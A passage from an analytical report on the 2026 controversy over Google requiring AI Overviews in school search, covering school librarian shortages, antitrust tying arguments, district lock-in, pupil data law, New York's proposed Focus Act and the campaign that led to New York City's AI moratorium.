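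State rules require much more than this. They call for a full-time certified librarian in every secondary school with over 700 pupils, but Chalkbeat found in 2023 that nearly a third of schools that size had none in their budgets. In New York Teacher's *Stop shelving school libraries*, the teachers' union complained of lax enforcement. The rules also call for a weekly library lesson for seventh and eighth graders, but one librarian told Chalkbeat that she taught four of her school's roughly 60 classes in those grades. She had also spent most of April and May in the teachers' cafeteria because the school was using the library for exams.

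Philadelphia has a worse shortage of school librarians than New York. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the district once had a certified librarian in each of its more than 200 schools, but had only three district-wide in 2024–25. Education Week's 2018 analysis of federal data found that losses nationwide had been worst in districts serving pupils of colour.

For a child in a school without a librarian, the choice in November was between search links with an AI summary and search links without one. If the protesters won AI-free search, the school would still have no librarian. The shortage is also the fault of school districts and the people who fund them, and it began long before AI Overviews. Defenders of AI search could add that a quick explanation helps most where there is nobody to ask, as they argue about pupils without tutors.

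The librarians' best answer is that these pupils are also the least likely to have learned how to check an AI summary. An AI Overview that is wrong one time in ten does less damage in a school where every seventh grader has had a year of lessons on judging sources. Where nobody teaches such lessons, the case for turning the summaries off is stronger, at least for younger children. The argument is about who is harmed by errors, and it holds even if AI search is more accurate on average than what the pupils would have found for themselves.

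Search was never a substitute for a librarian. Google's list of links replaced the card catalogue and, for many families, the encyclopaedia, but it did not teach children how to frame a question or when to distrust a website. Pupils copied from the first result long before AI wrote answers for them. AI search comes closer to doing a librarian's job because it picks out sources and explains what is in them, but it does this without information about the purpose of the assignment.

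Even a well-staffed school could not send every question to the library. A librarian who had ten hours a week for individual pupils and spent ten minutes with each could hold 60 conversations a week, so each pupil in a school of 700 would get one about every 12 weeks. Librarians reach far more children by teaching classes, and their value lies mostly in preparing pupils to search alone. According to the UFT, the contract for librarians in New York's elementary schools provides for twenty 45-minute lessons a week on finding and evaluating information.

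Librarians can also help children they never meet by choosing the databases that a district buys. Common Sense Media advises elementary schools to keep pupils off Google for research and to use databases and other tools that school librarians have vetted. One librarian in a central office could vet them for dozens of schools. The databases cost money and cover fewer subjects than the web, but an eight-year-old writing about volcanoes doesn't need the whole web. For young children, this is more practical than putting a librarian in every school or running a long campaign to persuade Google to change.

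### Librarians who teach AI

Many librarians do not want AI removed from schools. In 2025 the American Association of School Librarians published a book by Delandrus Seales on using AI in school libraries. Its parent body, the American Library Association, announced the book in *AI guidance for school librarians* (2025), which calls the arrival of AI "exciting and transformative" as well as disorienting. In *Google AI Overviews Are Here to Stay*, Withorn, a university librarian, argues that librarians should teach people how to use Google's AI summaries because this is now how searching works.

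At the American Library Association's conference in June 2026, Michael Hanegan, who runs an organisation focused on the future of learning, warned librarians against ignoring AI. He said his mother often falls for faked videos, and asked which institution would help people like her if libraries did not. "Disengagement from AI guarantees your vulnerability," he said, according to American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026). The panel discussed libraries in general, and an adult who chooses to attend a class on AI is in a different position from a child whose school laptop shows AI answers by default. But a school librarian could make the same argument about a pupil who has AI search on a phone at home.

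Amanda Kordeliski, the president of the school librarians' association, takes a position between these enthusiasts and the protesters. She runs the libraries in Norman, Oklahoma. When she once searched for ways to overcome an iron deficiency, an AI Overview told her to carry rocks in her pocket. She told K-12 Dive that her pupils become wary of the summaries after one of them puts something "wildly inaccurate" into a presentation. Her rule for them is "trust but verify". She has found that many of her colleagues around the country have removed pupils' access to the AI chat in Google Search on school devices.

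Teachers and librarians can use the faults in AI summaries to teach. Torney suggests having a class run the same search several times and discuss why the answers differ. Pilgrim has pupils look up each important claim in a summary separately and treat a precise figure with no source as a warning sign. These lessons are good, but they take time a librarian could spend on other things. Kordeliski's pupils complain that an AI Overview makes more work for them because they have to find its errors.

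At the conference in June, Marshall Breeding, who edits a guide to library technology, called the spread of AI "inevitable". But he urged librarians to push back against their suppliers so that it "continues to be optional". A librarian who teaches AI every week could therefore have signed the Google employees' petition, but AIM's demand to get AI out of New York's schools would end those lessons.

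## Who should decide what technology a classroom uses

A parent could accept everything Google claims about AI search and still object to how it is reaching schools. The objection is about who has the power to decide, and it would apply however good the product was. Evidence about children's imagination or the accuracy of AI Overviews therefore cannot settle it.

### Four complaints about Google

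The broadest complaint is that public schools should decide how to teach, rather than their suppliers. Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, wrote that "no corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children", and Pak photographed a protester holding a sign with those words. Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools told Eng that a for-profit company was dictating how technology works in schools, including how well it protects children and how much it exploits them commercially.

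Suppliers have always influenced teaching. A textbook publisher decides what goes into a chapter, and a teacher who dislikes it can usually only skip it. But a publisher can't rewrite the copies a school already has, whereas Google can change Search in every classroom overnight. The complaint is most convincing about such changes. A school should be able to refuse a new feature in a product it already uses without losing the product.

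Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, wrote that Google was using "its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion". Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, suspected retaliation. According to Merod, Gonez told a committee meeting on 13 November that the timing was "not coincidental", because the two largest districts had just taken a stand against AI. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but equally consistent with Google responding to complaints that it had switched Gemini on for pupils in August without asking.

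Protesters also believe that Google wants pupils as future customers and that it profits from their data.

### How a district gets locked in

Nobody forced districts to use Google's products. They became dependent through decisions that made sense at the time.

A district usually starts with the software. Google gives schools the basic versions of Classroom, Docs and Drive for free, so a few teachers can try them without a long budget debate. Then the district needs laptops, and Chromebooks are cheap and work well with the software teachers already know. By 2017, Chromebooks made up more than half of the digital devices going into American classrooms (Rogelberg, 2026, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). In 2024–25, about nine in ten public schools had a laptop or tablet for every pupil, according to federal data reported by News From The States.

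After a few years, the district has invested much more in Google than the price of its laptops. Teachers keep their assignments in Classroom. Pupils keep their essays in Docs and use their Google accounts to sign in to other companies' software. Technicians know how to run one system, and new teachers learn it from their colleagues.

When Google changes its terms, the district has to weigh the new terms against how hard it would be to leave. It may stay even if it would never have accepted those terms at the start. Google can therefore make its products somewhat worse for schools, without threatening anyone, before many of them will leave.

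This power has limits. Eng writes that Chicago's schools have built Google's technology deeply into their infrastructure, and that Google's move appeared to exploit such dependence. Yet earlier in the year, Chicago had scrapped a plan to use Gemini in its high schools. A district that depends on Google can still turn down an additional product, but it has much less say when Google changes something that pupils already use. This is why AI in Search caused more trouble than the Gemini chatbot did. ABC News reports that Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles information officer, described the November plan as "a deeper embedding of AI into the education suite". Districts would find AI far harder to refuse if Google made it a condition of using Docs or Classroom.

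### Whether the November terms break competition law

In competition law, tying means refusing to supply one product unless the customer also takes another. A company that makes canning machines might require its customers to buy its salt too. Tying is often legal, as when a shop sells shoes only in pairs. American courts have usually looked for four things before condemning a tie outright.

| What a court looks for | The November terms |
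|---|---|
| Two separate products | Disputed. Google describes Search and AI as deeply integrated, but users can already remove the AI answer by adding "-ai" to a query |
| One product as a condition of getting the other | Yes, for a school that wants Search |
| Market power in the product the customer wants | Probably, since a court has found that Google has a monopoly in web search |
| A substantial effect on sales of the other product | Doubtful, because many of the objecting schools want no AI from anyone |

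In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general web search, where it handled about 90 per cent of queries. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive deals for distributing Search and the Gemini app and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google and the Justice Department both appealed in early 2026.

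A court ruling therefore supported Khan and Mamdani in calling Google a monopoly. But having a monopoly is not illegal in itself, and Mehta was judging Google's deals with companies that distribute its search engine. He did not rule on whether Google may put AI answers on its own results page or require schools to accept them.

Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor and one of the best-known American writers on competition law, thinks a tying claim by the schools would fail. His argument in *Will Antitrust Law Force Google to Provide Search Without AI?* (Hovenkamp, 2026), published two days after Google's announcement, depends on who loses from the tie. A competitor loses a customer if Google makes a school take its AI when the school would have chosen the competitor's, but no competitor loses anything if the school wants no AI at all. He compares such a school to a customer who wants the bakery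 to take the nuts off its brownies and doesn't plan to buy nuts elsewhere.

The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), and lower courts have applied the idea to cable television. A household that wants 10 channels and has to buy 230 may be getting a bad deal, but that alone does not harm rival broadcasters if the household would never have paid for the other 220.

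This is a strong argument against a claim by Los Angeles, which has stopped all its pupils from using generative AI. It is weaker against a district that wants Google's links with another company's AI tutor. Three Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, raised this possibility when they asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate. They accused Google of using its dominance in search to "leap-frog" other AI tutoring companies by forcing Guided Learning on schools.

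The protesters overstated how much Google was forcing on schools. A school that turns Search on can choose the version without Guided Learning, and Google has not said that a school using its AI must give up anyone else's. But a free tutor that comes with Search could still take business from companies that charge for theirs. For a good case, investigators would need evidence that schools had dropped or declined a competing tutor because Google's came with a search engine they wanted.

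Google's critics can take some encouragement from the Microsoft case. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had broken competition law, partly by mixing the code of its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and giving users no ordinary way to remove it. This made computer manufacturers less willing to install a competing browser alongside it. However, the court treated tying as a separate question and wanted a lower court to weigh the benefits of integration against the harm, because combining software can be good for users. The government could also point to an obvious victim, Netscape, which made the competing browser.

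Based on the evidence available by early December, the November terms are probably not illegal tying when applied to schools that reject all AI. A case about competing tutors is possible, but nobody has yet published evidence for one.

### Unfair pressure within the law

Khan's "coerce" and Sanders's "extortion" have both ordinary and legal meanings. In law, extortion involves obtaining something by a wrongful threat. A company can generally withdraw a free service it never promised to continue, so Sanders is better read as expressing anger than as accusing Google of a crime.

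The FTC can also act without showing harm to a competitor if a business practice causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Officials would have to show that AI search injures pupils, and Google would reply that schools can avoid the injury by leaving Search off. The evidence on AI Overviews is probably too weak for such a case now. The evidence on AI Mode would be stronger if the family in the Emma lawsuit proves its allegations.

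Pressure can be unfair even when it is legal. A common way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask whether people who refuse end up worse off than before. If Google had offered schools an additional AI product, pupils in a district that refused would have carried on as before. Under the November terms, a district that refuses loses a search engine it has relied on for years, so by this test Google's announcement is closer to a threat.

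Google owes schools reasonable notice and a chance to adjust, because they planned lessons around Search and Google encouraged them to build their teaching on its products. This is true even though nobody is entitled to a free service forever. A change in early 2027 would come in the middle of a school year, only a few months after the announcement. Critics can reasonably call this unfair pressure, though they have not shown that Google broke the law.

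### Customers for life

Some of the evidence that Google sees pupils as future customers comes from its own documents. NBC News reported on them in January 2026 under a headline about a "pipeline of future users". AIM listed the report in *Tell Google* and dated it 23 January. The documents became public as exhibits in a federal case in Northern California, where school districts, families and states accuse several companies of harming young people through social media. Google is a defendant because it owns YouTube.

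One exhibit is a Google presentation from November 2020. According to Rogelberg, its argument was that using Google's products at school would turn pupils into future customers, and it included the sentence "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson said that the documents mischaracterised the company's work. That objection is weaker because the slides are Google's own, although one team's presentation may not reflect company policy.

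The presentation supports the protesters on one point by showing that somebody at Google saw commercial value in reaching children through their schools. It can't explain the decision to put AI in schools' search results, because it was written two years before ChatGPT appeared. It also doesn't show that the plan works. Apple gave computers to schools in the 1980s with similar hopes, and many of the children who learned on them later bought PCs.

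Businesses normally want loyal customers, but schools are different because pupils have to attend and the public pays for the laptops. A school can end up recruiting customers for a company without deciding to. Teachers could reduce this by having pupils use several companies' tools, though a district that has just standardised on one system will find that inconvenient.

### What Google may do with pupils' data

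AIM told its supporters that children should not have to give up their personal data to get a public education. The concern goes well beyond Google. In September, Fernandez (2026) wrote in *The Backlash Against Too Much Tech in Schools is Good for Democracy* that the average district had used 3,001 different digital tools in a year. She worried that companies could share or sell what they collect about pupils' health, grades and behaviour, or that hackers could steal it. These fears are reasonable for an industry of that size, but they are not evidence of how Google handles pupils' data.

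The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, the main federal law on school records, generally requires schools that take federal money to get a parent's consent before sharing a pupil's records. An exception covers companies doing work that school staff would otherwise do, as long as the school keeps direct control over the records and the company uses them only for that work. Google's agreement with schools relies on this exception. Parents cannot sue a school or company under FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that it gives individuals no such right.

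A second federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC has allowed schools to consent for parents when a company uses the information only for education. Some states go further, and New York's education law bars companies from selling pupils' personal data or using it for marketing.

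Google's terms divide its products into core and additional services. In the core services, which include Classroom, Docs and Gmail, Google promises to show no advertisements and to handle pupils' data on the school's instructions. Additional services, such as YouTube and Maps, fall under Google's ordinary privacy policy, which gives it more freedom to use information to improve and develop its products. Google has treated Search as an additional service. Even in additional services, it promises not to use school pupils' personal information to target advertising.

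The protesters' charge that Google profits from pupils' data could mean that Google sells school records or uses them to target advertisements. Google's terms forbid both, and the rally organisers offered no evidence that it breaks those terms. The charge could also mean that Google uses pupils' activity to improve products it will later sell, which the terms for additional services leave room for. A district that wants AI search could ask Google to put it under the stricter terms for core services.

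### What it would cost to leave

Elected school boards chose Google's products and could have chosen others, as the company's defenders can point out. But most boards chose a search engine that gave pupils a list of links, years before AI Overviews existed, and agreeing to that product didn't mean agreeing to every future version of it. Boards deserve some blame if they signed up without asking for notice of major changes or thinking about how they would leave.

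Defenders can also reply, with some force, that other search engines exist. Most of a district's dependence on Google has little to do with Search. Invented figures for a district with 20,000 pupils and 1,300 teachers illustrate how much the cost of leaving varies.

| Change | Assumed costs | Total | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use another search engine | 200 hours of technicians' time at $60 an hour | $12,000 | $0.60 |
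| Also replace Classroom and Docs | Two days' training per teacher at $400 a day, and $200,000 to move files | about $1.25 million | about $63 |
| Also replace the Chromebooks | A $400 laptop for each pupil | about $9.25 million | about $463 |

If the district expects to use its system for another five years, replacing Classroom and Docs would be worthwhile only if keeping them did more than about $13 of harm per pupil per year. For the search engine alone, the threshold is 12 cents. Google therefore has little power to hold a district "hostage" through Search, as Gonez put it, unless the alternatives are much worse.

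Other search engines may be somewhat worse. The table leaves out the time pupils would lose if a new one gave them poorer results. Technicians would also have to check that it blocks explicit material and that pupils cannot turn its AI features back on. DuckDuckGo, for example, lets users switch off its AI answers, but a district needs a setting that covers every pupil. Mehta's ruling also weakens the reply that schools can use another search engine, because he found that Google's illegal deals had helped to keep its competitors small. Schools might have had better alternatives without those deals.

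Replacing the laptops could cost less than the table suggests, because Chromebooks wear out anyway, and a district that buys something else as each group needs replacing pays only the difference in price. This takes four or five years, so it doesn't help a district that has to decide by early 2027, but it makes leaving a believable threat in the longer run. Google has a lot to lose, since education accounts for about 60 per cent of the world market for Chromebooks, according to an estimate Rogelberg cites. Several large districts leaving together would hurt Google in a way that one small district wouldn't.

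Another reply is that no supplier has to maintain every version of a free service. Hovenkamp's brownie analogy illustrates the legal point well, but the reply is less persuasive as an excuse for Google, which already plans two versions of Search for schools. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that integrating AI into everything surely reduced Google's internal costs, which would give the company a reason not to offer a third version. Bowen was guessing, but he may be right.

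The educational neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath could see a business reason for Google to push people towards AI, but not why it would help pupils learn. If many teachers agree with him, the policy could drive away some of the customers Google has spent years winning in schools.

### The remedies the critics want

In a letter to Sundar Pichai on 9 November, Senator Edward Markey demanded that Google reverse the policy and stop using its dominance in educational technology to force AI on pupils, according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). A voluntary reversal would be the quickest remedy, since Google could simply add a setting, but the company could later undo it.

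Charles (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*, that nearly 40 members of Congress supported the request by Casar, Balint and Jayapal for a federal investigation. Investigators could obtain internal documents and find out whether Google refused AI-free search for technical or commercial reasons. But competition cases are slow, and students can move up several grades before one is resolved. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020 and did not get a ruling on remedies until September 2025.

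State legislators could act sooner. The New York Focus Act, which Senator Andrew Gounardes promoted at the New York rally, would regulate much more than search. He told Gould that technology had a place in children's lives but that schools should use it intentionally (*Make classrooms analog again?*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Fostering optimal classroom use of screens (FOCUS) act* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

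| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Pre-kindergarten to fifth grade | Stop schools giving pupils devices, and generally keep pupils off other devices at school |
| Sixth to eighth grade | Limit pupils to shared devices, with staff supervising |
| Ninth to twelfth grade | Allow pupils their own school device only if a parent agrees, with separate consent for taking it home |
| AI | Ban generative AI and AI companions on school-issued devices |
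| Paper alternatives | Let families refuse a device when there is a reasonable way to do the work without one |
| Registration | Make suppliers register with the state attorney general and declare that at least one independent study found academic gains |
| Pupils' data | Stop suppliers using personal data for marketing, product development or training AI |
| Leaving a supplier | Let schools end new contracts within 90 days of giving notice, or at once if the supplier breaks the rules |
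| Penalties | Allow the attorney general to seek up to $15,000 per violation |

The bill has exceptions for pupils with disabilities, for translation, and for lessons that cannot be taught without the technology, such as computer science.

The requirement for a study would write the protesters' demand for proof of benefit into law, but it would be easy to meet. If a product does nothing for learning, a study using the usual 5 per cent significance test would still have about a 1 in 40 chance of showing an improvement by luck. If ten teams each ran such a study, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that at least one would find an improvement, and the supplier could cite that one. Legislators could fix this by requiring suppliers to disclose every study of their product, including those that found nothing.

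The bill does not mention search engines, so its effect on Google Search is uncertain. Its ban on generative AI would probably cover AI Overviews. If so, New York's schools could not accept Google's November terms on any device they issue, and they would lose Google Search unless Google offered an AI-free version. Another clause forbids school devices from letting pupils search for media unrelated to an application's instructional purpose. Read literally, it could rule out open web search of any kind, including the AI-free search that many protesters want. It would help if Gounardes clarified this before a vote.

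The right to end a contract would reduce lock-in less than it appears to, because a district that leaves Google on 90 days' notice still has to retrain its teachers and move its files. The limits on devices might reduce it more, since a school with a few carts of shared laptops has much less to replace than one that has given every child a Chromebook.

Gounardes introduced the bill on 21 August 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Rules Committee the same day. FastDemocracy's *S 10685* (2026) lists no later action or votes. The New York State Assembly's *A11669 Summary* lists an identical bill sponsored by Assembly member Sarahana Shrestha. Neither bill has become law. Unfinished bills lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends in December, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce them in January. News 12's *The future of AI in New York's schools* reported that legislators expected to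 debate the Focus Act in the new session.

Governor Kathy Hochul may be sympathetic. In June she said her gut feeling was that statewide limits on screen time in schools were "the way to go", according to the New York State School Boards Association's *Hochul mulls limiting screen time in school* (2026). But she did not commit to a ban on generative AI. The Senate also has to choose a new majority leader after the death of Andrea Stewart-Cousins, and that leader will have a large say in which bills reach a vote.

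### State rules or local choice

The Focus Act is a problem for anyone who says that schools should decide. If a high school wanted its pupils to use generative AI in history lessons, the state would normally forbid it on school-issued devices. Supporters can answer that legislators, unlike Google, are elected. That is a good argument for letting legislators make the rules, but it doesn't show that they know what a particular class needs.

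At an Assembly hearing on 1 December, New York lawmakers argued about who should choose classroom technology. *'Shame on you'* (Clark, 2026) described the hearing as heated at times. The state has no AI policy that binds every district, and its Education Department wants to keep it that way. Paul Cardettino, a department official, said local districts were best placed to choose their own tools. Assembly member Robert Carroll scolded the officials over their position and asked whether the state should have more than 730 separate policies, one for each district.

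Letting each of 730 districts set its own policy has some advantages. A mistake by one district affects only its own pupils, and districts can learn from one another. But a district with a few hundred pupils has no realistic chance of getting Google to build a new setting, while a statewide rule would give the company a strong reason to try. Local choice also requires someone in the district with the time and knowledge to say no. Melinda Person, the president of New York's state teachers' union, told News 12 that schools currently got "whatever these ed-tech companies can sell to a superintendent".

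## How educators and parents had campaigned before November

Many organizers of the November rallies had spent the previous year trying to persuade New York's mayor, rather than Google, to keep AI out of schools. By September, new rules had given them much of what they wanted. Those rules prevented the city from accepting Google's terms in November, which helped cause the dispute.

### A petition to a new mayor

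In *A Week Inside*, Clancy dates the coalition that became AIM to 2025. She is a Brooklyn mother of three who founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces. The campaigners held a public forum on 6 December 2025 and had a petition to promote by 22 December, according to NYC Public School Parents' *Our forum on the risks of using AI in schools* (2025). By then, Zohran Mamdani had won the election for mayor but had not yet taken office.

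Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy posted the petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*. It called for the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI, and to pause any AI that pupils use themselves or that mines their data, including AI built into a curriculum. The city would spend the two years working out how to assess the risks. The clause about built-in AI turned out to matter most, because by 2026 much of the AI in schools was arriving inside products they already had.

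Haimson and her co-signatories argued that AI harms learning and privacy, adds to pollution from data centres, and uses up money the city could spend on childcare or smaller classes. They overstated some of the science when they wrote of growing evidence that AI "rewires your brain", since the Boston essay study they cited did not show lasting change. They made a better argument by comparing AI with mobile phones, which they said schools had banned successfully but ten years too late. Refusing AI should also be easier than banning phones, since pupils bring their own phones but the school supplies the software.

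The campaigners sent almost the same text to Mamdani's transition team and asked him to act within his first 100 days. NYC-DSA Tech Action's *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools* reproduces the text. The group is part of the city's branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, Mamdani's own organisation, so some of the pressure came from people who had helped to elect him. The campaigners could also quote his response to a candidate survey, in which he had criticised the previous mayor's "cavalier approach" to AI and promised to consult parents, teachers and pupils before expanding it.

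### The draft guidance and the April rally

On 24 March 2026 the city's education department published draft guidance on AI and invited comments for 45 days. Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, describes it as a traffic light system that sorted uses of AI into barred, cautioned and allowed, and left pupils' own use in a vague middle category. According to Education Week (2026), teachers could not let AI decide a grade but could use it to plan lessons, write to families and analyse data.

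The AI Moratorium Coalition (AIM, 2026) rejected the draft the same day. Katie Anskat, a high school teacher, objected that the department would choose the tools but teachers and principals would take the blame when something went wrong. Haimson said the department's privacy checks amounted to a checklist, and that some products already in schools were being improved using pupils' data, which state law forbids. She sat on an official AI working group and said its members never got the promised chance to comment before the draft came out. Clancy complained that the department had quoted the Brookings report but left out its unfavourable conclusion.

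Anskat's objection is hard to answer. Requiring an adult to review whatever the AI produces offers little protection when one teacher has 30 pupils typing at once.

By then more than 1,500 people had signed the petition, and five of the city's 32 Community Education Councils, on which parents represent each school district, had passed resolutions calling for a moratorium. The next day, in the AI Moratorium Coalition newsletter *The City's AI Guidance Throws Kids to the Wolves*, Clancy called the comment period "window dressing" but urged supporters to use it to gather thousands more signatures.

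They delivered the petition on 16 April after a rally at City Hall. AIM's press release, *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (Class Size Matters, 2026), gives nearly 2,000 signatures, while Bamberger reported more than 2,200 in the Daily News (*NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*). An eight-year-old called Alma asked why the mayor, who says he doesn't use AI, wanted her and her friends to use it. Syeda Sara, a ninth grader, said that AI could be useful but that pupils were already letting it think for them.

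Haimson also criticized Google that day, in a speech that appears in NYC Public School Parents' *While we rally for a moratorium on AI, DOE officials mingle* (2026). She described a fifth-grade class whose teacher asked them to read a poem and draw a picture of it. Any child who didn't want to draw could upload the poem to Gemini and have it make the picture. The story is second-hand, from the mother of a boy in the class, but it illustrates the worry about imagination more clearly than anything in the petition.

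She also complained that education officials were at a technology conference in San Diego that Google co-sponsored, and she later counted at least 18 of them, including ten district superintendents. According to Haimson, Google had also helped pay for the draft guidance. This gave parents a reason to doubt that the department was judging Google's products independently, though it doesn't prove that Google influenced what the guidance said.

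### Fairplay's call for a five-year pause

Fairplay published its national call on the day of the rally, and its director, Josh Golin, spoke at City Hall. *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026) lists 120 organisations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada among its signatories. They wanted a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI in schools, from pre-kindergarten to twelfth grade.

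Fairplay's letter, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), sets conditions for ending the pause. AI products would have to improve learning without cognitive offloading, resist use for cheating, respect privacy and the climate, and never replace a teacher. They would also have to show "absolute safety". No product used by millions of children could meet that condition, so a literal reading would make the pause a permanent ban.

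They also overstated the case against tutoring software. They wrote that pupils who study with chatbots do worse in tests even when the software withholds answers, but the Turkish mathematics trial found no such harm.

Clancy wrote the letter with four others, which linked the New York campaign to the national one. Six of the eight groups that signed the November call to protest had also signed Fairplay's letter in April. They were AIM, Schools Beyond Screens, Illinois Families for Public Schools, OR Unplugged, Turning Life On and the Distraction Free Schools Policy Project. The other two, Comix Action and the Massachusetts AI Action Network, had not. The letter was also signed by Four Norms, whose website carried the call, and the EdTech Law Center, whose lawyers represent Emma's family. These existing ties help to explain how the organisers could arrange protests in six cities within eight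 days of Google's announcement.

### A seven-hour meeting and a council majority

On 27 April the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, withdrew his plan for the city's first high school devoted to AI. AIM counted this as a victory, but the plan would also have closed a popular middle school, and many of the parents who fought it wanted that school to expand.

Two days later the Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on the school system's contracts, met for seven hours. Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC* reports that over 100 New Yorkers demanded a moratorium, while Asmar, also of Chalkbeat, writes that more than 100 testified about AI and most opposed any use of it in the classroom. One parent said the city called AI inevitable but wouldn't tell her which applications her children were using.

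The panel then voted down a contract for a product aimed at children from pre-kindergarten to second grade, as NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026) announced. This win was more direct than the one over the high school, because it kept a specific product away from young children. Samuels met the campaigners soon afterwards.

On 9 June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council wrote to Mamdani and Samuels. Bamberger, in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*, reports that council member Alexa Avilés drafted the letter with education advocates. It was therefore not an independent judgement on the campaign's claims, but it had wide support, with signatories ranging from democratic socialists to a Republican from Queens. The council members asked for an immediate pause until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails", however long that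 took. Some later accounts, including Gioino's, say they demanded a two-year pause, but that was the petition's demand, which the letter only mentioned.

Samuels had by then admitted that he "missed the mark" with the draft. His spokesperson told News 12 New York that the previous administration had pushed AI without properly involving families, and that Samuels would not do the same. Later that month the council held a hearing on technology in schools, and artists published their own letter. After the hearing, *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium* (2026), from the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, argued that decades of classroom technology had enriched a handful of companies without helping pupils succeed.

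### The teachers of MORE-UFT

MORE-UFT is a caucus, or organised faction, within the city's teachers' union, the UFT. It takes a harder line on AI than the union's leaders do. The AFT had named the UFT the "foundational partner" of the training academy that AI companies fund.

Three MORE-UFT members were among the petition's first signatories. One was Martina Meijer, an elementary school teacher who spoke at City Hall in April and led the rally outside the panel's meeting. In AIM's reply to the draft guidance, she called AI in schools a labour issue. She argued that teachers have too much work, but that AI would take skill out of the job without solving that problem.

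This argument complicates AIM's position because the petition was mainly about AI that pupils use, and a ban on that would still let a teacher have AI write every lesson plan. If AI damages teaching as a profession, teachers' use of it is at least as serious a problem as pupils' use. The caucus lost on this question, since New York's eventual policy lets teachers go on using AI to plan lessons.

By July more than 4,000 people had signed the petition, according to Meijer (2026) in *MORE-UFT and the AI Moratorium Coalition Push to Hold Mamdani Accountable*. Of all the documents from before November, this post is the closest to the later case against Google. MORE-UFT pointed to HMH, a publisher whose reading curriculum many superintendents had chosen under a five-year contract. The caucus said HMH had since become an AI company that also sells a curriculum. MORE-UFT also asked what would stop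 suppliers of free AI from charging high prices once schools had adopted it. Both points are about lock-in, and the HMH example resembles the later complaint that Google changed Search after schools had come to rely on it.

The caucus had a weaker case when it wrote of "corruption" in connection with a Google-backed fellowship for education officials. It quoted the fellowship's aim of finding people to "convert skeptics" to AI. That aim is a good reason to ask whether a fellow should help set AI policy, but it is not evidence that anyone broke a rule.

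### What New York decided

Mamdani and Samuels announced the city's moratorium on 2 September in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the school system, for the 2026–27 school year.

| Subject | What campaigners had asked for | What the city decided |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years (AIM) or five (Fairplay) | One year |
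| Younger pupils | No student-facing generative AI | None from the classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade |
| High schools | No student-facing generative AI | Five pilots for up to 50,000 pupils, and two 45-minute lessons about AI each year |
| Companion chatbots | Part of the general pause | Banned in every grade |
| Software | No new contracts for products that use AI | A review of every technology tool in schools |

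The city described 50,000 as about 5 per cent of its pupils. But the moratorium leaves only the roughly 300,000 high school pupils eligible, so the pilots could reach one in six of them. Each school may enter at most five classes, and a trained teacher must supervise. The five tools do not include Gemini. Pupils may use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for no more than 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a mathematics coach, for no more than 20.

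New York City's public school policy still lets pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and those on career courses use some AI. These exceptions partly answer a complaint from Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, who told Axios that sweeping bans could take useful tools away from such children (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). Fairplay called the policy a step in the right direction but said it had too many exceptions and too short a term (*Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy*, 2026).

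Mamdani justified the moratorium by saying he had not seen a study showing benefits in elementary or middle schools, apart from research funded by companies that stand to profit. The two encouraging trials described earlier do not contradict him, because the Nigerian pupils were in senior secondary school and Google's researchers helped run the British trial.

### Los Angeles and Chicago

In Los Angeles, by contrast, senior administrators imposed the moratorium without the school board's approval. The board had voted unanimously in June to limit screen time, and the administrators decided that complying meant no generative AI for pupils on district devices. Board members learned of this at a committee meeting on 2 September, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Kelly Gonez had thought that older pupils could still use AI after lessons on digital responsibility.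 Nick Melvoin didn't object to the rule but was uneasy that the board had never approved it.

Parents from Schools Beyond Screens had come to the meeting to demand a moratorium, but learned that one was already in place. Bridie Lee put aside her speech, thanked the officials and said that "perhaps our work here is done". Work remained, however, because pupils could still see AI Overviews in Google Search.

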